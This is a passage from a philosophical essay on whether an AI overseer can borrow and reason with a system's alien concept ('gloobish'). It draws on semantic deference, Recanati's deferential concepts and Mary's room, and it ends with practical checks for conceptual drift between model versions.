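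Burge's patient depends on experts because he is willing to let them correct him. The overseer can be equally willing, although she understands much less about gloobishness than the patient does about arthritis. She must defer to the system only about which property "gloobish" stands for, so that she can still doubt that district 14 has it. A patient can likewise accept his doctor's account of what "arthritis" means and still suspect that the doctor misread his X-ray. If the overseer defined "gloobish" as "makes the red light flash", the system could never call a district gloobish by mistake, and she would have nothing to check.

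Cappelen and Dever point out that Kripke's and Burge's arguments start from how people happen to behave. If people ignored the history of names and refused correction from experts, the arguments would fail for their language. Eklund replies that some connection with the environment might still be necessary for words to mean anything, even if communities differ in how the connection works. But if Cappelen and Dever are right about the details, what "gloobish" means when the agency uses it depends partly on whether its staff go back to the system when they disagree about a case.

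Cappelen and Dever also consider a way of acquiring a machine's concepts without deferring to it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory, and so part of his mind. If an AI system could be part of someone's mind in this way, she might inherit its concepts. The man in their example always carries the notebook, can easily consult it, endorsed its contents in the past and automatically believes what he reads in it. An overseer who automatically believed the system's reports would no longer be overseeing it. Clark and Chalmers treat these conditions as provisional, so a weaker link might be enough, but nobody has worked out how weak it could be.

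### Deference inside and outside the meaning

Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of introducing "gloobish". In semantic deference, relying on the system is part of what the word means, so calling a district gloobish means saying that it has whatever property the system is signalling with its red light. In metasemantic deference, relying on the system fixes what the word means but isn't part of the meaning. If the system is picking out a property *P*, the overseer's word simply means *P*.

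The difference affects what she says about other circumstances. If district 14 is gloobish, and the system did nothing to make it so, then the district should still be gloobish in a circumstance where nobody built the system, since people there would have died just as young. The table compares three ways of introducing the word. As before, *w* is any circumstance, @ is the actual one, *d* is a district, and *g* is the rule that fixes what the system's word applies to.

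| How the overseer introduces "gloobish" | When it is true of *d* in *w* | Would district 14 be gloobish if nobody had built the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description: "has the property the system signals" | *d* has, in *w*, the property that the system signals in *w* | No, because nothing signals a property there |
| Description with "actually": "has the property the system actually signals" | *d* has, in *w*, the property that the system signals in @ | Yes |
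| Metasemantic deference | *g*(*w*, *d*) is true | Yes |

The plain description has the absurd consequence that the agency could rid all 120 districts of gloobishness by unplugging the system, without saving anyone. Similarly, if the developer retrained the system in June and the light began to respond to something else, the number of gloobish districts could fall from 120 to 40 without any change in the districts themselves.

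A defender of the plain description could reply that it has another reading, which gives the right answer. We first find the property that the system in fact signals, and then ask whether district 14 would have had that property anyway. Adding "actually" forces this reading, which is why the second and third rows agree in every circumstance.

They still differ in meaning. Suppose a laboratory in Norway builds a separate system, which finds the same property and reports that district 14 has it. If the overseer's word means "has the property that our system actually signals", her claim is about a particular machine with no connection to the Norwegian one, so it differs from the Norwegian system's claim. It also differs from her own system's claim, which was about a district and not about the system's red light. With metasemantic deference, the overseer and both systems could be making the same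 claim.

This is close to Cappelen and Dever's reason for thinking that semantic deference is too easy to be of much use for most communicative purposes. They stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever a certain string of Greek from the opening of the *Iliad* means. A reader who knows no Greek can then use the word, but gains nothing more than they would from quoting the Greek.

Words that are easy to introduce can still be useful, as Cappelen and Dever's own book shows. They describe a neural network that people have trained to blink at photographs of stop signs. The network actually responds to some very complicated property of the image data, perhaps one that no human language can express. They name this property "S", and joke that our language can now express it. They then ask whether S and stop signs reliably go together. A few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign can make such a network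 misclassify it, which shows that they don't always. Cappelen and Dever could ask this question and find evidence about it using a name they had introduced in one sentence. So semantic deference can be enough for investigating the property that a system signals, but it isn't enough when the overseer wants to assert or deny exactly what the system claimed.

### Whether people can defer to a machine

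Anyone can stipulate a description, but metasemantic deference requires us to be related to the system in a way that makes our word mean what its word means. Cappelen and Dever have two worries about this.

One objection is that deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking that they know more about the subject than we do. It may not make sense to respect an AI system, and it may not have knowledge as we understand it. But people have used objects to fix what a word stands for without respecting them. Until 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris set the length of the metre. Kripke used this example to show that a description can fix what a word stands for without being part of its meaning. The bar could have been slightly shorter, but a metre would still have been the same length. The overseer could likewise use the description "the property that the system signals" to fix what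 "gloobish" stands for, without making the description part of the word's meaning. She would need to be right that there is such a property, but she would not need to respect the system.

Cappelen and Dever accept that deference is only one possible way to acquire the system's meanings. They think the concern applies to other methods too, because people have to be related to the new meanings in whatever way makes a language the one they actually speak. David Lewis thought this relation depended on a convention in which the members of a population try to say only what is true in the language and trust each other to do the same. Cappelen and Dever think acquiring the system's meanings might be hard or impossible if those meanings depended on such conventions and the system could not take part in them.

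They also worry that human deference may be the wrong kind. It helps to fix meanings within human languages, but it may not be able to carry a meaning over from an alien one. Some alien kind of deference might be necessary, or the alien language might be "deference-proof". This seems less troubling for a word like "gloobish", because the overseer's word belongs to English and so human practice settles what it stands for. The system's workings settle only what the system's own word stands for. If that word stands for a property, an English predicate can stand for the same property.

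A deference-proof expression would have to do something other than stand for a thing or a property. "Ouch" may be an example. On the view Cappelen and Dever sketch, it expresses the speaker's pain without describing it. A nurse can't express her patient's pain by deferring to him and saying "ouch", but she can report that he is in pain. If the system's outputs worked like "ouch", the overseer could report on them but couldn't use them by deferring to the system.

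All of this assumes that the system's word has a meaning to borrow. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that it doesn't, because models lack the necessary intentions. Even if that is right, the overseer could name whatever property sets off the light, as the miners could name their gas.

### The dispute over piggybacking

In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson discusses "piggybacking", or stipulating that a word of ours refers to whatever another speaker's word refers to. Hofweber had already suggested that people could borrow names and predicates from aliens. He adds that borrowing a name and borrowing a predicate may be equivalent. District 14 is gloobish if and only if it has gloobishness, so a name for gloobishness might be all the overseer needs.

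Not everyone would accept this. As Eklund notes in *Varieties of Alienness*, Gottlob Frege held that a name and a predicate can never refer to the same thing, while Russell held that they can. If Frege was right, a name for gloobishness does not refer to what "is gloobish" refers to. The overseer can avoid this dispute by borrowing the word as a predicate, which English grammar allows.

English may have no such place for other alien expressions. Eklund imagines angels who use an expression *E* to represent something, *X*, through a semantic relation that human languages lack. People might say "let *F* refer to what *E* represents". Eklund objects, in a passage from *Alien Structure* that Richardson quotes, that even if *F* then refers to *X*, it does not represent *X* in the way *E* does. Someone who shares Frege's view could even doubt that *F* refers to *X* at all, since *F* is a name and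 *X* may not be the kind of thing that names refer to.

To see what "in the same way" might mean, suppose the letter "A" means exactly what "Socrates is wise" means. Both represent the same fact, but only the sentence shows it as an object having a property. Philosophers call a representation perspicuous if its structure corresponds in the right way to the structure of what it represents. For example, someone might think "There are no dinosaurs" is more perspicuous than "The number of dinosaurs is zero", because the second sentence makes it look as if the fact involves a number. Eklund objects that *F* represents *X* as opaquely as "A" represents Socrates being wise.

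Richardson replies that "A" is opaque only to someone who doesn't know how to read it. Let the crossbar stand for Socrates, let the upside-down V stand for being wise, and let the fact that they touch represent that Socrates is wise. The letter now displays the same structure as the sentence. In mathematical terms, there is a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, from the parts of the letter to the parts of the sentence. A map *h* preserves structure if combining two items and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating each item and then combining them:

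*h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*)

Here ∗ combines items in one system and ∘ combines them in the other. Richardson then imagines an alien symbol, a dot inside a circle, and introduces "CO" to stand for whatever that symbol stands for. One can stretch the dot into a C and the circle into an O, so Richardson concludes that "CO" can display whatever the alien symbol displays.

Eklund might answer that the relevant structure is logical form, not the shape of the symbols. "Socrates is wise" has two parts that contribute to its logical form, whereas "Socrates instantiates wisdom" has three. Richardson thinks that people can stipulate logical form too, by declaring that the second sentence has the logical form of the first. For the alien case, Richardson proposes stipulating that *F* has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the alien term perspicuous.

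The reply is weakest at this last step. In the Socrates case, we understand both sentences, so we can say which part corresponds to which. Richardson concedes that nobody can construct the map in the alien case, because that would mean describing the alien structure in our terms. We can only describe a map that we would like to exist. Richardson asks what would make the stipulation impossible, but in every example that makes it look possible, the speaker already knew both structures.

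Richardson would need a map that keeps the differences that matter to the aliens, and a map can preserve structure without doing this. The map that sends every whole number to 0 preserves addition, because 0 + 0 = 0, but it erases every difference between the numbers. The stretched dot and circle do not provide the map Richardson needs. In the alien symbol the dot is inside the circle, while in "CO" the C is beside the O, and for all we know the aliens use "inside" to represent something. A map could translate "inside" as "beside", but only someone who already knew what "inside" represented in the alien language could tell whether this was right.

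Stipulating what a word refers to is also different from stipulating its logical form. I can put a button on a chessboard and stipulate that it moves like a certain piece in a game nobody here knows, but nobody here will then know how to move it. Eklund discusses a similar stipulation, that "S" is an unstructured sentence which is true in the same circumstances as "snow is white". He says one possible response is that such a stipulation always fails and "S" only looks unstructured. If people can't remove structure by stipulation, it is doubtful that they can add it that way.

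Richardson's doubt that Eklund has a clear account of "the same way" is better founded. In *Varieties of Alienness*, Eklund finds problems with perspicuous representation. On one proposal, a truth is perspicuous if each of its parts corresponds to a part of the fact. But then "the emerald is grue" seems to match the fact that the emerald is grue just as well as "the emerald is green" matches the fact that it is green. Eklund is willing to drop the notion and ask only whether a sentence is true. That would weaken his case against piggybacking, which Richardson thinks can plausibly produce true sentences, even if people cannot understand them directly.

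The overseer can avoid most of this dispute. She borrowed a predicate and uses it as one, so "District 14 is gloobish" represents a district as having a property, just as the system's sentence does. Eklund's objection would matter to her if the system's word belonged to a category that English lacks.

### Naming a whole claim

If we can borrow names for stars and properties from aliens, we could presumably borrow names for whole claims too. If "Bob" named the system's claim about district 14, the overseer could say "Bob is true" instead of stating the claim. The same method works for any claim, however strange its structure, so it threatens to make every fact expressible.

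One objection is that "true" might not apply to Bob. Someone might explain the word by saying that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and so on for every sentence she understands, but this explanation doesn't cover claims she can't state. Hofweber mentions that it is controversial whether we have a truth predicate that covers every proposition, but he doesn't rely on this doubt.

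Hofweber counts contents coarsely, so he treats "Bob is true" and "District 14 is gloobish" as having the same content, since they are true in exactly the same circumstances. One could reply that their contents differ, but he avoids this because distinguishing contents so finely can make ineffability trivial. If only Hofweber can have the thought he expresses at noon by saying "I am hungry now", then some facts are ineffable for everyone else, but for an uninteresting reason. He instead restricts the loans. Aliens may lend us a name for any object except a "content-like" one, such as a proposition or a fact.

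Hofweber presents this restriction as a middle ground that leaves a substantial question to ask. That is a reason for some restriction, but it doesn't show that this is the right one. The restriction also has a gap. Suppose the aliens number the claims and lend us one predicate, "veridic", which is true of a number in any circumstance just when the claim with that number is true in that circumstance. Numbers aren't content-like, so we may refer to them all. Being veridic also passes Hofweber's suggested test for properties, since some numbers have it and others in the same world don't. If the claim about district 14 is number 4,071, then "4,071 is veridic" is true in exactly the circumstances in which district 14 is gloobish. The same word would let us express every other numbered claim.

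A better reason to exclude these tricks is that they don't let the overseer make the same claim about other districts. "District 14 is gloobish" mentions the district it is about, so once she has the sentence she can also say that district 15 is gloobish, or that no coastal district is. Evans made a similar ability a condition of having thoughts at all: someone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *b* is *F*, for any other *b* she can think about. "Bob is true" contains nothing the overseer could use to make the corresponding claim about district 15. "4,071 is veridic" lets her substitute another number, but she doesn't know which number goes with district 15.

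We could therefore require that a sentence mention what the claim is about and that its user be able to recombine its parts. This is more principled than banning one kind of object, and it would also exclude the property that a teacup has exactly when district 14 is gloobish, because the claim is not about teacups. But it treats sentences differently even when they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so Hofweber could not adopt it and keep contents as coarse-grained as he wants.

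The overseer could still deny "Bob is true", bet on it, or decide to buy filters if an independent test supports it. But she would have to ask the system for a new name whenever she wanted to make a claim about another district.

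## What an overseer can believe and know with a borrowed word

Suppose the overseer has successfully borrowed the word "gloobish" from the system, so that both use it for the same property. She trusts the system's report and sincerely tells her director, "District 14 is gloobish." She may well be right. But she could not tell a gloobish district from any other, so it is unclear what she believes when she says this. It is also unclear whether she could know that the district is gloobish, however reliable the system is, because nobody can know a fact they can't represent.

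### Holding a sentence true

People often accept sentences they only half understand. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, explains this by distinguishing two ways of believing. A person treats an intuitive belief simply as a fact, and freely reasons from it and acts on it, much as a mouse runs when it notices a cat. She holds a reflective belief because another of her beliefs supports it, such as the belief that a trustworthy person said it or that someone has proved it.

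In one of Sperber's examples, a girl called Lisa has only ever used "Sun" as the name of a single object. Her science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa now believes intuitively that the teacher said this, and that there are millions of things like the Sun. She will also say "There are millions of suns" herself, but Sperber thinks she can't believe that intuitively, because she doesn't yet have a general concept of a sun to think with. She keeps the sentence in mental quotation marks, accepting it as true in whatever sense the teacher meant it.

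A person can also understand a reflective belief well. A student may accept a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and later because she has followed the proof. An overseer who uses the word "gloobish" is still like the student before she followed the proof, relying on the more capable system as she relied on her teacher.

People often drop the quotation marks around what they are told. If a railway clerk tells a traveller that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, she may remember the time for months after forgetting who told her. But a sentence she only half understands has to stay in quotation marks, because she has no other way to represent what it means. Sperber thinks this is a good thing, because someone who used such sentences freely as premises could contradict herself without noticing.

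In the agency's records, "District 14 is gloobish" keeps its quotation marks, which remind the staff where the claim came from. "People in district 14 will lose two years of life without filters" contains only familiar words, so a year later the staff could be treating it as an established fact, having forgotten that the system was their only source. The agency should therefore take particular care to record the source of claims written in familiar words.

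### What the belief is about

Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, considers a woman whose doctor tells her that she has arthritis. She has no idea what arthritis is, but she tells her husband that she has it. Keith Donnellan suggested that she believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, also separate the conventional meaning of a sentence from the belief that someone expresses with it. They question whether considering something true is always the same as believing it.

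Recanati thinks the woman believes exactly what the doctor believes, but thinks of the disease in a different way. When the doctor says "You have arthritis" and she says "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" refer to the same woman in different ways. They likewise have different concepts of arthritis. The doctor's concept helps him diagnose it, while hers refers to it as whatever he means by the word. Recanati calls hers a deferential concept.

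In 1997 he had proposed that people build such concepts with a deferential operator, the mental equivalent of quotation marks. It takes a word *s* and a competent user *x* of that word, and gives a concept *R*ₓ(*s*) that follows this rule:

content of *R*ₓ(*s*) = the content that *s* has for *x*

If *s* is "gloobish" and *x* is the system, the content is the property of being gloobish. Only the rule, not the content, mentions the system. So when the overseer uses a word with metasemantic deference, she has a deferential concept in mind. On Donnellan's view, her belief would be about the system's word, as it would be with semantic deference.

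Woodfield objected that people come to understand words by degrees, whereas a thought either contains quotation marks or doesn't. Recanati accepted this and now thinks people use something like the operator only when they knowingly quote a word, as when a visitor to Prague orders "kachna" without knowing that it means duck. In other cases, the word itself serves as a deferential concept from the start. With "elm", for example, that concept gradually merges with a person's own concept of that kind of tree as she sees more elms. An overseer who slowly learned to spot gloobish districts could therefore think about the same property throughout.

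This kind of deference has to end with someone who uses the word without deferring. If everyone used "elm" for whatever other people meant by it, Recanati argues, the word would not stand for any tree. Suppose the agency publishes hundreds of reports about gloobish districts, and the developer trains the next version of the system on them. The agency and the new version might then each use "gloobish" for whatever the other means by it. Unless one of them still deferred to the old version, the word would no longer stand for anything, though the reports might still look the same.

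Tyler Burge goes further than Recanati. On his view, someone with a partial understanding can have the ordinary concept itself, and not just another concept of the same thing. An opponent might say that Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, has a private concept, "tharthritis", which covers thighs as well as joints. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, sets out three of Burge's replies:

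- Even if the patient has this private concept, he could have the ordinary one too.
- If he had only the private concept, he could not agree with his doctor that he has arthritis in his ankles. Nor could he share the belief that arthritis is a disease with a doctor who speaks only Chinese.
- When the doctor corrected him, he would answer that his belief was true and that she was quibbling about words. In fact he admits that he was wrong.

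The overseer would react to correction in the same way. If she assumed that only towns could be gloobish, and the system then applied the word to a farming district, she would say she had been mistaken.

But Burge's patient knows a good deal about arthritis, and Ball allows that an extremely confused person might have no definite belief. The overseer is not confused, but she knows very little about gloobishness. Recanati's account fits her case better, because he applies it even to a woman who has no idea what arthritis is.

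| View | What the overseer believes when she says "District 14 is gloobish" | Does she believe what the system's sentence means? |
|---|---|---|
| Donnellan | The district has the property that the system calls "gloobish" | No |
| Sperber | Intuitively, that a reliable system reports that the district is "gloobish"; reflectively, the reported sentence | Only reflectively, inside quotation marks |
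| Recanati | The district is gloobish | Yes, using a different concept |
| Burge | The district is gloobish | Yes, using the same concept |

Recanati and Burge seem to be right about what the overseer believes, and Sperber about how cautiously she should use that belief. The dispute affects what she can know. If she can believe that district 14 is gloobish, her thin understanding of the word need not prevent her from knowing it on the system's word. As Ball points out, Burge's patient can learn from someone else that arthritis is a disease of the joints. The overseer would still need good reason to trust the system. If Donnellan is right, even with perfect evidence she could learn only that the district has the property the system calls "gloobish".

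### Mary and the colour red

In a passage that Recanati quotes, David Kaplan remarked that his colour-blind dog can't think that Kaplan is wearing a red shirt, but a colour-blind colleague can think even that Aristotle wore one. Frank Jackson's much-debated thought experiment describes a more extreme case. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. Jackson argued that she would learn something when she left the room and saw red, and he concluded that some facts are not physical.

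Many physicalists, who think everything is physical, replied that Mary gains only a new concept, which people normally get by having the experience. She then uses it to think about a fact she already knew. If they are right, some words have meanings that nobody can fully borrow, and "gloobish" might be one of them.

Ball denies that Mary needs a new concept, and Michael Tye published a similar argument in the same year. Ball distinguishes a concept from a conception, the set of beliefs that goes with it. By talking to people who see colours and deferring to them about the word "red", Mary can acquire their concept of what seeing red is like, though her conception is poorer. After leaving the room she could truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." She could not have wondered about that without the concept.

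While she was in the room, Mary also had many correct beliefs about seeing red, such as that it is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. If she had been using the wrong concept, she would have to learn all of this again outside. She would even have to learn that what it's like to see red is not a number, though this would not surprise her.

In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept, but replies that having a concept is different from mastering it. In his example, Joe, who knows almost no chemistry, and Josie, an expert chemist, may both know that water is H₂O, but only Josie has mastered the concepts involved. On Alter's view, seeing red gives Mary the mastery she lacked. Mastery also affects what a person can work out. Someone who has merely heard of prime numbers could not prove that there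 are infinitely many of them, even if her reasoning were otherwise perfect.

Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that mastery is too mixed a notion to explain much. A pianist who improvises brilliantly but can't read music and one who plays every note correctly but without feeling both fall short of full mastery, in different ways. Mastering a concept can likewise involve recognising examples, drawing inferences, judging imaginary cases or having had certain experiences. Someone who thinks that 1 is a prime number hasn't fully mastered the concept, but Ball thinks she could still prove that there are infinitely many primes. He also doubts that gaining mastery amounts to discovering something. Hilary Putnam, who could not tell elms from beeches, might have improved his mastery of the concept of an elm by taking a botany course, but he would not have discovered there that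 elms are trees.

An agency does not have to settle this dispute. Alter is right that someone can have a concept without being able to reason with it as an expert would, and Ball is right that "she lacks mastery" leaves open which abilities are missing. So the agency should find out whether the overseer can do the particular things her job requires, and should not treat her fluent use of "gloobish" as evidence that she could spot a mistake.

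Mary is also much better placed than the overseer. She knows which wavelengths of light people call red, so with the right instrument she could sort red tomatoes from green ones and catch a lecturer who had mislabelled them. Millions of people outside her room can see red, and one day she may too. The overseer has no theory of gloobishness and no human colleague who can recognise it, and she may never be able to recognise it herself.

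### Knowing what a word means and thinking the thought

*How to Speak an Alien Language* compares two accounts of what it takes to understand a sentence. On the indirect account, a hearer understands it by knowing, believing or perceiving that it means a certain thing. On the direct account, she understands it by believing or entertaining that thing when she hears the sentence. Roughly, a beginner in French hears "Il pleut" and thinks "that means it's raining", while a fluent speaker thinks that it is raining.

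Richardson argues that people could understand an alien language indirectly. We can know what a word refers to without knowing much about the thing, as people can know what "water" means without knowing anything about hydrogen or oxygen. We probably could not understand the language directly, because that may require mental abilities we lack. Richardson leans towards treating the two accounts as descriptions of different kinds of understanding, but does not decide which account is correct.

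But indirect understanding can amount to very little. The visitor to Prague knows that "kachna" means kachna, and the overseer knows that "gloobish" means gloobish. To know more than this about the word's meaning, the overseer must be able to think of the property it stands for. If Recanati is right, she can do this with her deferential concept. But then she can also entertain the thought that district 14 is gloobish, so she seems to have some direct understanding as well. If she can think of the property only inside quotation marks, as Sperber would say, it is less clear that she knows what the word means, and not just that it means something. So Richardson's distinction is less sharp for a borrowed word than it first appears.

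Richardson also considers languages stranger than the system's, such as one that people could understand directly only by forming mental images. That language would be alien if understanding human languages never required mental imagery. "Gloobish" is an ordinary predicate, so understanding it might require only a concept that nobody has managed to teach the overseer, rather than an unfamiliar kind of thinking.

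### Reasoning with a borrowed word

Whatever exactly the overseer believes, she can reason with it. Suppose the system reports that all gloobish districts are coastal and that district 14 is gloobish. She can conclude that district 14 is coastal. If *G* stands for being gloobish and *C* for being coastal, the argument runs:

1. For every district *d*, if *G*(*d*) then *C*(*d*).
2. *G*(14).
3. Therefore *C*(14).

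Any argument of this form is valid, whatever *G* stands for. Sperber suggests how someone might reason this way with a sentence she is only quoting. She temporarily removes the quotation marks, combines the sentence with other premises, and attributes the conclusion to the original source. The overseer therefore concludes that, if the system is right, district 14 is coastal.

If a map shows that district 14 is 80 kilometres inland, she knows that at least one of the two reports is false, although she can't tell which. She can also apply the general claim to districts that the system has never examined. If district 1,001 is inland and the claim is true, the district is not gloobish. If she counts 90 districts with old water mains among the 120 gloobish ones, she can compare that proportion, three quarters, with the figure for the other 880.

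These inferences are sound only if the reports are true and "gloobish" stands for the same property in all of them. Suppose the claim about coasts came from the March version of the system, and the verdict on district 14 came from a June version that responds to a different property. Then *G* would stand for different properties in the two premises, and the conclusion would not follow.

She would also miss contradictions that depend on what the words mean. A geologist would object to "igneous limestone", because igneous rock forms from molten material and limestone is sedimentary. Someone who had borrowed both words would see nothing wrong with it. If the system described district 14 as both gloobish and "trelline", the overseer would not know whether a district could be both. She would notice a problem only if the system had also told her that no gloobish district is trelline.

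Recognising new cases is harder still. The rule about coasts tells her that an inland district is not gloobish. But if district 1,001 were on the coast, she could not tell whether it was gloobish, even after visiting every street and reading every record, because she would not know which details mattered.

For the same reason, she may not notice that a claim is implausible. A cook who knows saffron would question a recipe for four people that called for half a kilo of it, but someone who knows only that it is a spice might add it to the shopping list. Suppose the system reports that district 15 stopped being gloobish overnight. This could be as ordinary as a change in the weather or as absurd as a mountain range disappearing. She might have reason to question the report if past reports showed that no district had ever changed so quickly, but she could not judge for herself how quickly a district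 could change.

She would also struggle to notice what the system has overlooked. A doctor who reads that low iron explains a patient's tiredness can ask whether anyone has tested the thyroid. The overseer can suggest familiar causes of early death, such as smoking or polluted air, but the real cause might be another alien property that 118 of the 120 gloobish districts happen to share. She could ask the system to list other properties that might be the cause, but could not tell whether it had left one out.

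## Finding out what the system's word stands for

An overseer who reasons from several of the system's reports assumes that "gloobish" stands for a property, and for the same one each time. Either assumption could be wrong. She can look for signs of either mistake without understanding the word, or ask the system to explain the word or teach it to her.

### Whether a model's words refer

Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the text message.

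The trail is a tempting choice because Luke's word refers to Peano through a chain of earlier speakers, as Kripke would expect, even though Luke's only information about Peano is false. A model trained only on text has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges, but its training text comes from the same chain, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model needs no more access to that chain than Luke has.

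They don't claim to have settled the matter. The model would also have to belong to the community that uses the word, and perhaps intend to use it as others do. They warn against setting this requirement too high, since children refer to things without a clear idea of what a linguistic community is. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text on a screen. If he learned to communicate fairly normally this way, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano.

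Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that history helps to fix reference but deny that it is enough. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and understands her to mean the equipment, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. They argue that speakers need intentions even when they defer, and that language models have none of the right kind because training teaches them only which tokens, or pieces of text, tend to follow which.

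One of their supporting points, that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word means in context, is weak because it is true only of the first step. Later layers adjust the numbers to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different encodings in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. That difference may still fall short of an intention.

They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same internal settings as one trained on English, so nothing inside the model could make its words mean what ours do. This doesn't undermine Mandelkern and Linzen's view, because they already think that reference depends on things outside the model.

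Their own argument covers "district 14", which people used before the system did, but not "gloobish", which the system introduced. We still need to explain what first attached "gloobish" to a property.

Cappelen and Dever offered such an account in their 2021 book. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye present it, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant cause of a set of information the system received in training. One could extend this to properties. If a single feature of the districts produced most of the patterns behind the red light, "gloobish" would stand for that feature. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that most effects do not represent their causes. They add that a name such as "Muhammad" has millions of bearers, so the information associated with it may have no dominant cause. If the dominant cause is a famous boxer, a system that tells some other Muhammad his credit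 score is talking about the boxer. "Gloobish" could also lack a dominant cause if two unrelated features of the districts had each produced half of the patterns.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people can still learn from a model's output by giving it an "ersatz meaning", which they do by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. When a chatbot outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly", readers choose the meaning of "bat" that makes the sentence relevant and true. The overseer can't do this with "gloobish", because she has no candidate meanings to choose from. She would instead have to name whatever property sets off the light. Whether there is a single such property depends on how the system behaves, so she can investigate that question even while philosophers disagree about intentions.

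### How a machine's meanings might be fixed

Cappelen and Dever suspect that the usual theories of what fixes meaning don't fit machines. If words get their meanings from speakers' intentions and a system has no intentions, perhaps the programmers' intentions count instead. What the language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might also depend partly on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text. The meaning of "gloobish" might depend on how hospitals coded the records in the system's training data. Two systems running the same program could then mean different things by the word because one learned from Scottish records and the other from French ones.

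However, not just anything can fix a meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or intentions, Alex replies that rocks work differently, and that the quartz crystals in the upper left give this rock its meaning. Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this reply by comparing meaning with a recession. A recession is a kind of economic slowdown, so a society without money or banks could still have one if its members bartered less, but not just because everybody needed a haircut.

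Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what meaning is for. People use names to collect information about distant things that they track imperfectly. A name does this better if a chain of use connects it to its bearer than if it depends on its users' descriptions, which are often mistaken. This would explain why chains of use fix what names refer to. Cappelen and Dever call such an explanation "meta-metasemantics", and they hope that people and machines share enough purposes for one explanation to cover both. If they don't, we can look for common ground at a higher level of explanation, and so on without limit.

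Eklund objects to this endless series. If each level determines the one below it, a word's meaning depends on an infinite chain of further facts, and many philosophers think such chains are impossible. He suggests there may be just one general account of what fixes meaning in any language, with the accounts for English and for an AI system as special cases. Similarly, the general formula for the area of a triangle covers right-angled triangles, but it isn't a deeper fact that determines their areas.

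Eklund also thinks we can show without AI that existing theories are too narrow. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, who is identical to a human being molecule for molecule but came into existence by chance. Some theories say that only creatures with an evolutionary history can have meaningful thoughts, so they imply that Swampman has none, which is hard to believe. Eklund thinks Swampman is in some ways a better example than AI, because one can always say that it is merely convenient to treat an AI system's outputs as meaningful.

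Eklund's picture is simpler, but his general account would still have to explain why the quartz crystals don't count. Cappelen and Dever's question about purposes is a sensible way to start, and the overseer can use it too. The agency wants the word "gloobish" to predict and prevent early deaths. If one property explains why the system succeeds at this, that property is the best candidate for what the word stands for. If two properties explain the success equally well, there may be no fact about which of them the word stands for.

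### Four ways for borrowing to fail

The system's word might not stand for anything. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that materials released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. No such substance exists, and things burn by combining with oxygen. Yet the chemists used the word consistently, taught it to their students and largely agreed about which materials were rich in phlogiston. The theory ran into trouble because metals gained weight when burned, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. A few chemists responded that phlogiston must have negative weight.

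Consistent use of "gloobish" should therefore not be enough to reassure an overseer. She has better evidence that the word is empty if claims about gloobish districts hold for the original 1,000 but keep failing elsewhere, and each failure leads to another exception. A simpler check is to resubmit 100 districts with the data columns reordered. If 30 verdicts change, the red light depends partly on the spreadsheet's layout. But even an empty word can be used to describe a real discovery. Joseph Priestley, for example, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". So if "gloobish" turned out to be empty, the agency should still find out why so many people in the 120 districts were dying young.

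Agency staff might gradually come to use the word for something else, as happened with "Madagascar". To check, the overseer could take 50 districts for which staff used the word without consulting the system, and submit them to it. If the system agreed about 48 of them, staff would still be using the word much as it does. If it agreed about only 20, they probably would not be. She should always compare staff usage with the original system's verdicts, because she could miss a series of small changes if she compared it only with last year's usage.

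Retraining could change what the word stands for all at once. The agency should keep a copy of the March version of the system and run it alongside the June version on the same records. If they disagree about 40 of the 1,000 districts, the June version might be better at detecting the same property, or it might be detecting a different one. A doctor who withdraws a diagnosis of pneumonia after a second scan still means the same thing by "pneumonia". But astronomers changed what "planet" applied to in 2006, when they adopted a new definition that excluded Pluto without having discovered anything about Pluto that day.

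Later deaths in the 40 disputed districts would help decide between the two explanations. If they fit the June verdicts better than the March ones, the new version has probably corrected the old one's mistakes. If the June version has become worse at predicting deaths and better at predicting hospital spending, the word probably stands for something else now. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a different property might also happen to predict deaths better. Until she has more evidence, the overseer could write "gloobish (March)" and "gloobish (June)" so that nobody combines the two by accident.

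Two systems might use the same word for different properties. To check for this, the overseer could give the same districts to the agency's system and the one in the Norwegian laboratory and see whether their verdicts match.

### What 300 agreements show

Suppose she picks 300 districts at random from those the agency deals with, leaving out any that either system saw in training. Neither system can see the other's answers, and they agree on all 300.

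Let *p* be the proportion of all such districts on which they would disagree. The chance of finding no disagreements in 300 random districts is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

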